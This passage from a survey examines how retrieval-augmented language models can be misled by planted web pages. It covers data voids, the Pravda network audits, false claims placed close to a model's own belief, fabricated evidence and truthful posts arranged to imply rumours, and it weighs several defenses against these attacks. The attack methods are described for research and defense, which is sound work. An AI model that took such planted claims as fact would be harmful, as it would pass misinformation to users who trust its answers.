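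Calderon and colleagues report that reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't produce directly. A defense that asks the model for a quick answer from memory may therefore miss knowledge that the model could have recalled by reasoning first. Reasoning can't recover facts that the model never stored, which include private information and most events after its training.

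Retrieval also works less well on obscure questions. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that embedding-based retrievers do much worse than keyword search on simple questions about named subjects, and work mainly for subjects that were common in their training data. The honest page on a rare subject may therefore rank too low for the model to see.

### Following a passage that is plainly wrong

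Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, measured how far a model will follow a false passage when it doesn't know the answer. (They are a different team from the one behind TrustRAG.) They used ClashEval, a set of questions with matching passages on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records, geography and recent news. They sorted the questions by asking the model each one 32 times without a passage and counting the correct answers:

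- Highly known: at least 85% correct.
- Maybe known: 30% to 85%.
- Weakly known: above zero but below 30%.
- Unknown: none correct.

They then changed the answer in each passage by an offset of 20, 40, 60, 100 or 200 and left the rest of the text unchanged. For example, one question is about the year of a census that counted 35 people in an Iranian village. The correct answer is 2006, and the altered passages give 1966 or 2106. The prompt contained four worked examples, the question and the altered passage. They measured the share of the model's answers that repeated the false claim.

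On highly known questions, this share fell quickly as the offset grew. On weakly known and unknown questions, it stayed above 70% even at the largest offsets. A model can tell that a census can't have taken place in 2106 without knowing anything about the village, so it evidently seldom made that check. The main chart covers one model, but a repeat with six open and closed models showed the same pattern. The description omits the number of questions in each tier. Each question came with a single passage, so the experiment shows how easily a model believes one document, not how it weighs several.

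Their own defense, SR-DCR, stages a debate between two copies of the model. One sees the passage and defends it, while the other sees only the question and argues against the passage. A third copy judges whether the passage is reasonable. If the judge accepts the passage, the system gives the passage's answer. Otherwise, it gives the model's own answer if the model's confidence in it is at least 0.90, and abstains if the confidence is lower.

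The table shows the share of correct answers on 600 questions, half with altered passages and half with correct ones. "Memory" is the model's accuracy on the altered-passage questions when it answers without the passages.

| Model | Memory | Altered, no defense | Altered, SR-DCR | Correct passage, no defense | Correct passage, SR-DCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 9% | 30% | 99% | 96% |
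| GPT-4o | 50% | 42% | 55% | 99% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48% | 16% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 43% | 48% | 99% | 91% |

A fifth model, Llama 3.3-70B, improved from 10% to 28% on altered passages. Its memory figures are identical to Haiku's at every offset, probably because of a copying error.

With altered passages, SR-DCR scored within five points of what each model could answer from memory. It lets models use what they know but can't supply answers they don't have, so the best it could do on the remaining questions was abstain. Zhou, Wu and colleagues don't report how often it did, but their figures allow a guess. Each offset had 60 questions, and nearly all the other methods' scores are multiples of one in 60, while several of SR-DCR's scores only fit totals of 54 to 59 questions. If the missing questions are the ones it declined, it abstained on at most six of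 the 60, and most of the questions it didn't answer correctly got a wrong answer rather than an abstention.

### What the defenses do without a prior

Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG on the assumption that the model's own knowledge is unavailable or unreliable, because otherwise nobody would need retrieval. The keyword method therefore relies on the retrieved documents. If both the true and the false answer pass its threshold, a model with no prior knowledge of the answer has to guess between them.

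The token method follows the documents when $\eta$ is 0. Now suppose $\eta$ is 1, two planted documents each make the model almost certain of the same false next token, and one honest document makes it almost certain of the correct one. The false token leads by about 1, which isn't more than $\eta$, so the system writes what the model would have written with no documents, which is another guess if the model doesn't know the answer.

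AstuteRAG lets the model omit the memory passage when it cannot answer from its own knowledge. The answer then comes from the best-supported group of documents, and an attacker can supply that support with several documents that agree. If the model invents a passage instead, AstuteRAG treats it as one more source. The procedure ends by choosing an answer, so it has no obvious point at which to abstain.

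TrustRAG's cluster filter doesn't rely on the model's own knowledge, so it can still remove a group of similar planted documents. The conflict stage then keeps the most consistent information, which is whatever the surviving documents agree on if the model doesn't know the answer. Removing the memory passage, the closest thing to a test of this case, more than tripled the success rate of a single planted document on NQ and MS MARCO. Llama could answer most of these questions and could still use its knowledge while reading, so the success rate may be higher on questions it can't answer.

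### Does PRA-RAG's evidence support its claim?

Tan and colleagues justify PRA-RAG partly by arguing that AstuteRAG and TrustRAG are unreliable when the model knows too little to recognize a poisoned document. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They compare the defenses on NQ, MS MARCO and HotpotQA with two small models, without separating the questions the model can answer on its own from those it can't.

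The attack success rates only partly fit the claim. With one planted document in eight, the rate was 3–10% for TrustRAG across all six combinations of model and dataset. For AstuteRAG it was 5–9% with Mistral-7B but 14–30% with Vicuna-7B. The comparison does not show whether Vicuna knows less than Mistral, which might explain the difference. Most questions in the three datasets are about popular subjects.

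AstuteRAG had a clearer problem even without an attack. On HotpotQA, Mistral answered 55% of questions correctly with ordinary RAG and 35% with AstuteRAG. On NQ, it answered 61% and 48%. This supports the charge that AstuteRAG is unreliable, though the cause could be the extra steps rather than missing knowledge. The ClashEval results are better evidence for Tan and colleagues' claim, because Zhou, Wu and colleagues sorted those questions by what the model knew.

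### Declining to answer

A system that can't determine whether a document is true could report that instead of answering. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and a refusal does neither, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

That probability is hard to estimate when planted documents affect the estimate. In the earlier odds illustration, two false documents on a no-prior question leave the reader 90% sure of the false answer, so a rule that refuses when confidence is low would not stop it. The system has to measure the model's confidence before it reads anything, as SR-DCR does. But SR-DCR uses that confidence only after the judge has rejected the passage. On a no-prior question, the judge and the critic know no more than the model does, so the judge will often accept a plausible falsehood.

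Under a stricter rule, the system would refuse every question that the model can't answer from memory. Attackers could no longer exploit those questions, but the rule would also remove most of the reason for having retrieval. Mistral-7B answered 69% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly with documents and 8% without them, so the rule would lose at least 61 correct answers in every 100 questions. In a company's help desk, where nearly every question is about private information, the system would refuse nearly everything.

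A milder rule would refuse only when the documents disagree and the model has no prior knowledge to decide between them. It would refuse fewer questions, but it does nothing when every retrieved document that answers the question is planted, which is most likely on topics with almost no reliable pages. It also lets an attacker make the system refuse by planting one document that contradicts the honest ones. Some attackers want refusals. Tan and colleagues tested a published denial-of-service attack in which a single "blocker" document makes the system refuse a question.

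Refusals also distort the usual measurements. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so Tan and colleagues also ask for a minimum accuracy. In their results with Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, PRA-RAG let the attack succeed on 3% of questions but answered only 37% correctly. The other 60% were refusals or other wrong answers, and they don't report the two separately, although a refusal does much less harm than a wrong answer.

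### Whether models know what they don't know

All of these rules need a model that can recognize which questions it cannot answer on its own. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found that a model's confidence before it reads the retrieved text is a fairly good signal. In all five models they tested, more than 88% of answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 were to highly known questions, and at 0.95 the share was above 95%. For models whose probabilities aren't available, they asked the same question 16 more times and counted how often the model repeated its first answer.

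This signal can fail on familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers into those that draw on something the model has learned about the subject and those that don't. Inside the model, the first kind looks much like a correct answer. On the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were errors of the first kind and 94% were errors of the second. On the most popular subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so nearly a third of the errors resembled correct answers. Ignorance of obscure subjects should therefore be easier to detect than mistakes about well-known ones, at least in this small model.

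Models can also be too cautious. Li found that heavily safety-tuned models can refuse tens of percentage points of questions that they could otherwise answer. A defense that treats these refusals as a lack of prior knowledge would discard knowledge that could have exposed a false document.

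## Web topics with almost no reliable pages

When the model doesn't know the answer, it has to rely on the retrieved pages, and some web topics have hardly any reliable ones. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries, especially obscure or rarely used ones, that return few or no results. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) describe in *Data Voids* how manipulators fill these gaps with their own pages. They consider most voids harmless until something, such as a news event, makes many people search for the same words.

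Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five kinds of void, which Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, summarize and apply to chatbots:

- Breaking news: people search for an event before reliable outlets have reported on it. After the shooting in Sutherland Springs in November 2017, searches for the town's name returned false claims that left-wing groups were to blame.
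- Strategic new terms: someone coins a phrase, publishes pages about it and encourages people to look it up. "Crisis actors" spread this way after mass shootings.
- Outdated terms: writers abandon a term while people still search for it, so new pages that use it have little competition.
- Fragmented concepts: different names for the same subject lead to different pages. In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of results.
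- Problematic queries: the question contains a premise that reliable sites don't address. "Did the Holocaust happen?" once brought up pages by deniers.

In the best-documented case, white nationalist groups had published pages built around the phrase "black on white crime". A man who searched for that phrase went on to read more about white nationalism, and in 2015 he killed nine people at a church in South Carolina.

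He was using an ordinary search engine, which at least shows where each result comes from. A reader might notice that the results are all blogs and fringe forums. Guerra and colleagues argue that a chatbot hides this warning sign because it turns the same pages into one fluent answer.

### Why voting and prior knowledge fail together

In a void, the share of honest pages that answer the question, $u$, can be zero, and a single planted page then wins a vote. RobustRAG would keep every keyword on that page, because its threshold falls to 0.2 or 0.3 when only one page answers. ReliabilityRAG would also keep the page, since nothing contradicts it. Cluster filters usually miss a lone page.

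The model's own knowledge is little help, because most voids concern recent events or invented phrases that were not in its training data. In the earlier odds illustration, a reader who starts at even odds reaches 75% confidence in the false answer after seeing one false document. A model could still reject a claim that conflicts with general knowledge, such as the claim that a hair tool cures headaches. But models may not make this check, since those in the ClashEval test usually accepted a census date in the future.

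RobustRAG's token method blocks a single planted page if $\eta$ is at least 1, but on a topic with almost no reliable pages, its fallback answer is a guess.

The search engine is also less able to keep the page out. Rieger, Dietze and Yu (2025) point out in *A Research Vision for Web Search on Emerging Topics* that ranking relies on clicks and links between pages, which a new topic doesn't have yet.

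### One planted page per topic

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, tested how often a page planted in a void reaches a chatbot's answer. They drafted 90 harmless false claims across the five kinds of void and kept 56. To confirm that a gap existed, they asked ChatGPT about each claim and usually kept it only if the chatbot searched the web and found little or nothing. They then published one page per claim, such as one that gave an invented reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red.

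They put 20 of the pages on an established site, 21 on new sites they had submitted to Google for indexing, and 15 on new sites they had not submitted. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, which produced 504 responses. The questions used the words an attacker would have encouraged people to search for. The results therefore apply to people who have already heard the claim or the phrase, and do not show how an attacker would reach them.

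The planted page appeared in 31% of the responses. Pages on unsubmitted sites never appeared, and excluding them raises the share to 42.3%.

| Site | Topics | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New, submitted to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Site visibility had a larger effect than any other factor in the study, although ChatGPT showed pages from the new, submitted sites slightly more often than pages from the established one. The three visibility levels differ in age, hosting and indexing at once, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

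The odds that the page appeared also varied with the kind of void. They were 3.6 times the average for breaking news and 0.29 times the average for problematic queries. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favor recent pages and that loaded questions may trigger the chatbots' safeguards, but they didn't test either explanation.

Topics of the same kind also differed a great deal. After accounting for the factors they varied, Guerra and colleagues attribute 37% of the remaining variation to unmeasured differences between topics. Each topic supplied nine of the 504 responses, so they are weaker evidence than 504 independent responses would be.

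Planted pages may appear in fewer responses when reliable pages already cover the topic. Guerra and colleagues attached an absurd claim to the Epstein files, which the press had covered heavily, and the planted page appeared in only one of nine responses. This was a single topic on a new site, and they ran no proper comparison with well-covered subjects.

Users could do little to keep the planted page out of responses. It appeared in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to skeptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates for the three chatbots were also close, at 30% to 33%. The test could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not smaller effects. When neutral questions included more phrases from the page, the rate rose from 31% to 39%.

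### Appearing in an answer and being endorsed

A page can appear in a response even if the chatbot didn't rely on its content. Guerra and colleagues counted three outcomes as success. In 144 responses the chatbot gave the page's content with a link, in five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the page among its sources.

Guerra and colleagues then checked the 149 responses that contained the page's content for any sign of doubt, such as a remark that the claim was unverified. Only 40 of them (26.8%) had one. The other 109, or 22% of all 504 responses, are the study's closest equivalent to an attack success rate. The measures differ because they didn't score whether each response affirmed the false claim, and a chatbot might cite the page for something harmless, such as the meaning of an odd name for two-factor authentication.

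The tone of the question affected warnings more than it affected whether the page appeared. The content came with a warning in 41% of responses to skeptical questions, 25% of responses to excited ones and 16% of responses to neutral ones. Even for skeptical questions, most answers presented the planted content as reliable.

Guerra and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they planted only one page per topic. Several pages on different sites could also make a claim look independently confirmed.

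### The dispute over the Pravda sites

The best-known real case is a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda (not the Russian newspaper's site). Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads the sites directly. For example, one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

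In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit that seemed to confirm this, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard asked 10 chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, prompting them about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request to produce misinformation. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of responses, which it blamed on deliberate flooding of search results and web crawlers.

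Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested that explanation with ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, and five about claims so specific that hardly anyone except the Pravda sites had covered them. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five percent of the responses supported a false claim.

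Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. *Talking points*, the resulting audit from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, covered broader subjects with plenty of press coverage, such as peace talks and refugees.

| Audit | Responses | Repeated or supported a false claim | Links to Pravda sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
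| NewsGuard | 450 | 33% | in 56 responses (12%) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% | in 34 responses (8%) |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | not measured | two links in total |

The NewsGuard audit and the one by Alyukov and colleagues differ much less on how often the sites appeared than on how often chatbots repeated the claims. The repetition rates differ partly because NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only responses that confirmed it. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones meant to get around safety filters. NewsGuard also tested at least six chatbots that the other audit did not.

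Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids because 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from their own prompts about obscure claims. If grooming had worked, they argue, links to the sites would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. But flooding succeeds most easily where few reliable pages compete, so even a successful flood would show up mainly on obscure topics, which weakens their argument.

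Their argument about intent is better. The network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would presumably concentrate on obscure claims. But republishing in bulk will also fill many voids unintentionally. For example, when NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The ban never happened, and the app had never been available in Ukraine, so reliable outlets had little reason to write about the subject.

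The explanations are therefore compatible, and the two sides have moved closer. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), a later article by a co-author of the NewsGuard audit, discusses the same problem. The two sides still disagree about how often ordinary users meet such claims. Alyukov and colleagues think this is rare because it takes both a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards.

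None of the audits can show whether the network has changed what the models learned in training, which is what "grooming" strictly means. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web and decided when to do so. Some developers already take precautions. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded the network's sites from its training data.

Maristany de las Casas's results suggest that voids explain the Pravda links better than they explain citations of Russian state sources in general. Only two links led to the Pravda network, but 18% of the responses cited state-attributed sources. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Chatbots can therefore cite such sources even when reliable pages are plentiful, especially if the user asks for pro-Russian evidence.

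Blocking the Pravda domains would help only partly. NewsGuard points out that new domains keep appearing and that the sites the network copies from carry the same claims. ChatGPT, for instance, cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia editors citing the network's sites, which lets its claims reach readers through a source that most systems treat as reliable.

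### Detecting a void before answering

A system that recognized a void could warn the user or decline to answer. Google has used banners in ordinary searches to warn when results are low in quality, poorly matched to the query or changing quickly. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The queries came from social media posts that told people to search for something. Manipulators also use this method to lead people to voids.

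About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the one for poorly matched results. The low-quality banner, which is the most relevant to planted pages, appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. Google had probably dropped it, since the quality of the results had barely changed. The banner had also been inconsistent. When Robertson and colleagues repeated the affected queries every few hours, an average of 3.2% lost their banner from one repeat to the next.

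They then trained a model on Google's banners to recognize similar result pages. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the pages as low-quality voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. Averaging the quality ratings of the websites in the results gave a similar range, 0.63% to 0.83%. A chatbot could run either check on its search results before answering. However, a check on site quality might miss the planted pages that did best in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, because they were on an established site.

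Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026), in *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media*, look instead for topics on which public interest has outrun publication. They studied five COVID-19 vaccines in six European countries between January 2020 and April 2021. For each day $t$ they computed

$$\delta_t = \hat{s}_t - \hat{d}_t,$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the supply of information (Facebook posts, tweets or news articles) and $\hat{d}_t$ is the demand for it (Wikipedia page views or Google searches). Each is divided by its own average over the whole period. An unusually low $\delta_t$ counts as a void. If supply doubles while demand rises to eight times its average, for example, $\delta_t$ is −6.

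Voids became common around the start of the vaccination campaigns and lasted up to 29 days. During them, the share of posts linking to sites with NewsGuard's top credibility score fell from 34% to 21% on Facebook and from 32% to 24% on Twitter. The share linking to the least credible sites rose from about 22% to 27% on Twitter but only from 5.5% to 6.1% on Facebook. This is a correlation, and Scalco and colleagues don't claim that the voids caused the drop in quality.

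The method could help with breaking news, but it has limits as an alarm for a live system. On simulated data, its alarms for large spikes were almost always correct, but its scores imply that it missed about half of those spikes. It relies on averages over the whole period, which are not available while events are unfolding. It also cannot detect a newly coined phrase, which has no history of searches or posts to compare.

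A more direct check is to count the independent sources that support a claim. Unlike RobustRAG's sliding threshold, a fixed minimum of two would stop a single planted page. But it would also block true facts that only one site reports, such as a small museum's founding year, and an attacker could get around it by publishing on a second site.

A system that tells the user when only one site supports a claim can still report facts found on a single site, and the warning is accurate whether or not the page was planted. Guerra and colleagues recommend flagging thinly supported claims, though they cite research in which people came to ignore generic warnings. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass their own warnings on to chatbots, but Google may no longer show warnings for low-quality results.

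## False claims close to the model's own belief

Outside data voids, the model often has a usable answer of its own, which a prior-based defense can compare with the documents. A near-prior falsehood is a false claim close enough to what the model believes to pass that comparison. Unlike DenialRAG's documents, which openly dispute the known answer, it avoids the conflict the defense checks for.

### Why the check has to tolerate small differences

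A model remembers many facts only roughly, so true documents often disagree with it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) report in *ClashEval* that GPT-4o answered from memory that a US congressman became a committee chairman in 1975, when the correct year was 1976. A defense that rejected every document that disagreed with the model would have rejected the correct one. Reliable sources also differ from one another because they round numbers or count in different years. A usable check therefore has to allow small differences.

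Suppose the correct maximum daily dose of an invented drug is 40 mg. The model's recollection is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mg. A defense rejects any document whose figure is more than $t$ mg from that recollection. A document that gives the limit as $x$ mg then passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-(x-40)}{5}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-t-(x-40)}{5}\right),$$

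where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Claimed limit | Passes if $t$ = 10 mg | Passes if $t$ = 5 mg | Average extra dose if $t$ = 10 mg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 mg (true) | 95% | 68% | 0 |
| 45 mg | 84% | 48% | 4.2 mg |
| 50 mg | 50% | 16% | 5.0 mg |
| 55 mg | 16% | 2% | 2.4 mg |
| 60 mg | 2% | under 1% | 0.5 mg |

The last column is the extra dose multiplied by the chance that the document passes. By that measure, the 50 mg claim does the most damage, because larger errors rarely pass and smaller ones add less to the dose. A tenfold error has practically no chance of passing. Halving the tolerance cuts the 50 mg claim's chance of passing from 50% to 16%, but the defense then rejects 32% of correct documents.

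Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the error. Taking 50 mg of a drug instead of 40 may do nothing if the drug has a wide safety margin, but could be dangerous if the margin is narrow. Harm can also jump at a threshold. If the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, a document that gives it as 32 is off by only 7%, but a reader who believes it and files on day 32 loses the right to appeal.

AstuteRAG and TrustRAG have no explicit tolerance like $t$. They let the model decide whether two passages conflict, so how large a difference they accept can only be found by testing the model.

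### ClashEval's measurements

ClashEval was the first systematic test of this kind. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,294 questions in six domains and gave six models one document with each question. They replaced the answer in the document with false answers at varying distances from the truth. For drug doses, sports records and figures in the news, they multiplied the correct value by factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted years by up to a century in 20-year steps. For names and cities, they substituted a similar real name, a fictitious name or a comical one.

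The further the altered value was from the truth, the less often the models repeated it. When the true birthplace was Simferopol, GPT-4o accepted Sevastopol, another city in Crimea, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". Individual answers were less predictable. Asked for the maximum daily dose of an antipsychotic, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted 45 mg, more than twice its own figure.

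The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the words of its answer when it had no document. For every 10-percentage-point increase in confidence, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the domain and model. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower that share by only 45 percentage points.

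When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time, so Opus resisted false answers better without rejecting more corrections.

ClashEval provides little evidence about very small falsehoods, because its smallest numeric change was 20% and its smallest change to a year was 20 years. If models keep accepting false values more often as the change shrinks, they would accept a one-year or one-digit change more often than any change in the test. Some reference answers are also unreliable. One gives the Olympic record for the 10,000 metres in speed skating as 49.45, which, if in seconds, implies a speed of about 730 km/h.

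### Tests on newer models

Tests on newer models support both findings, though none repeats the whole experiment. The closest is the 2025 test of SR-DCR, in which Zhou and colleagues altered ClashEval's passages by amounts ranging from subtle to blatant.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested confidence on 450 PopQA questions. For each question, a single sentence stated a false answer drawn at random from answers of the same type, such as another director for a film. In one condition, the model saw that sentence and then the question. In another, it answered the question from memory before seeing the sentence. The table gives the share of answers that adopted the false claim.

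| Model | Sentence first, popular subjects | Own answer first, obscure subjects | Own answer first, popular subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% |

The experiment used a subject's popularity as a proxy for the model's confidence. Once the models had committed to an answer, all of them except Gemini resisted false claims clearly more on popular subjects. GPT-5.5 knew only 62% of the answers to begin with, and a model may take a bare assertion just before a question as something the user wants it to assume, so the 99% for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it is more gullible than GPT-4o was in ClashEval. The experiment didn't vary how far the false answer was from the true one.

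*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) varied the distance between the group's answer and the model's own preference, but with word choices instead of facts. It tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it preferred. The model then chose between two of those words and two filler options, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

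With ten participants, the models picked the group's word 49 points more often than before if it was one they had often written themselves. The shift was 30 points for a new word close in meaning to their favorite, 24 points for one somewhat further away, and zero for a word with a largely different meaning. Adding participants beyond five made almost no difference. Choosing a word is a matter of taste, unlike giving a dose or a date, so the numbers don't transfer to retrieval. The pattern does suggest that repetition easily moves a model toward an answer it already treats as somewhat plausible, but has little effect when the model treats the answer as implausible.

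Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small steps could lead a model to an answer it would reject if given it directly, though they didn't test this. In a RAG system the steps would not normally add up, because the model starts each question with the same prior. They could add up in a system that stores its own answers and later retrieves them as documents.

A model may also trust a page more because most of it is correct. According to research reviewed in *Task Matters* (2025), models prefer evidence that fits what they already believe.

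### Fabricated evidence that fits what the model knows

A model can accept a claim far from its prior beliefs if the evidence for the claim is close to them. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired false claims with invented evidence that avoided contradicting widely known facts. They had models rate each claim's credibility with a belief score from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). On real-world misinformation from 16 datasets, evidence refined over five rounds raised the scores by 87.3% on average.

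| Model | Claim alone | With refined evidence | Relative rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.65 | 3.14 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.99 | 3.40 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.92 | 3.20 | 67% |
| Qwen-turbo | 1.41 | 3.12 | 122% |

The 87.3% figure is the average of the four relative rises, not the share of claims the models came to believe. It depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5's score rose by 1.49 points, which is a 90% rise on a scale from 1 to 5 but would be 229% if the same answers were scored from 0 to 4. In every case, the average moved from disbelief to slightly above the middle of the scale. The scores varied widely, so a model might firmly accept some claims and still reject others.

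The models rated each claim in light of the evidence, so some rise in the ratings is reasonable if the evidence looks sound. In a related dataset, human experts judged about 90% of the fabricated evidence to be credible. A person with no other source might also have raised their rating.

The related dataset has 4,800 false claims, which Wan and colleagues generated in three grades, from overt falsehoods to subtle distortions of real news. With no evidence, GPT-5 gave the overt falsehoods a score of 1.19 and the subtle distortions 1.94. With refined evidence, the scores rose to 2.86 and 3.91. The subtle distortions look safer when the rise is measured as a percentage (102% against 140%), but only because they started from a higher score.

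The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations on 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated, often from cautious to potentially harmful. Qwen-turbo's belief in the false claims was 23% higher on the same scale when it reasoned before answering. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favor a coherent account over one that matches their own knowledge.

Their proposed defense has another model describe the apparent intent of the evidence and places that description before the evidence as a warning. Warnings from GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence, lowered the belief scores by 32% on average. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B, which had not written it, lowered them by 11%. The tests measured belief only in false claims. Honest evidence for a true claim is also meant to support that claim, so the warnings may lower belief in true claims as well.

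### True statements that lead to a false conclusion

An attacker can mislead a model without making any false statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged accurate posts about six news events to hint at rumors without stating them. The 1,090 rumors came from Twitter. Fourteen models read the posts, summarized what had happened and then judged whether the posts supported the rumor. Twelve accepted the rumor more than 65% of the time.

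One rumor said the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, a French satirical magazine. The posts placed Merabet at the scene as the attack began and later reported his death. The model concluded that he died first, though neither fact gives the order of the deaths. In another case, the posts mentioned 13 people during the siege of a Sydney café, and the model took 13 to be the number of hostages.

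An attack can lead the model to a false conclusion using only statements that pass a check against the model's prior or a trusted source. The false part is the connection between the statements, which the model infers itself. A filter that looks for contradictions between documents also misses the attack, because the documents don't contradict each other.

Having several models vote helped little. When five copies of a model read the same posts, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. Another model that reviewed the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The rumors included unverified claims as well as false ones, so these rates don't exactly measure false belief.

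RobustRAG might do better because it has the model read each post separately. No single post says who died first, so the model should reply "I don't know" to each. Hu and colleagues didn't test this. Separate reading would also block true answers that depend on facts from two documents, as the answers to many HotpotQA questions do.

They instead built a monitor that labels each post as establishing the claim by itself or only making it plausible. It flags a feed when the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them establishes. The monitor flagged 91% of the misleading feeds and 4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. It is less useful for separating false claims from true ones. When Hu and colleagues built feeds around true claims in the same way, only 39% contained a post that established the claim, so the monitor would probably flag most of the rest.

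Telling the models about the alarm and letting them answer "uncertain" raised their accuracy by 6 to 29 points. The test had 158 rumors and 80 true claims, and it counted "uncertain" as correct for a rumor, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68% to 77% when invented names replaced the real ones, and lower with real names.

### Where a small lie can do damage

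A false document that changes a battle's date by a year or adds 3% to a city's population misleads the reader only slightly. An attacker who wants to reverse the answer to a question usually can't do it with a small change.

Small changes matter when someone acts on the exact value. For example, if a security flaw affects every version of a program up to 4.2.1 and a document says 4.2.0, an administrator who runs 4.2.1 will leave the flaw open. A model's own knowledge is unlikely to be precise enough to catch such a small error. Doses, legal limits, engineering tolerances and account numbers are vulnerable in the same way.

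People also miss such errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared two rounds of human and machine-assisted labeling of mistakes in RAG answers. Of the 3,540 errors that appeared only in the refined labels, 25% were numeric or logical inconsistencies. The models made these errors without an attacker, but a planted number could be just as easy to overlook.

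Health questions have high stakes, and the model may know the answers fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) uses questions and documents from two health-misinformation test collections, in which experts had labeled each document as helpful, harmful or neutral. It adds versions of the helpful documents that language models had rewritten, some to reverse the claim and others to introduce subtle inaccuracies.

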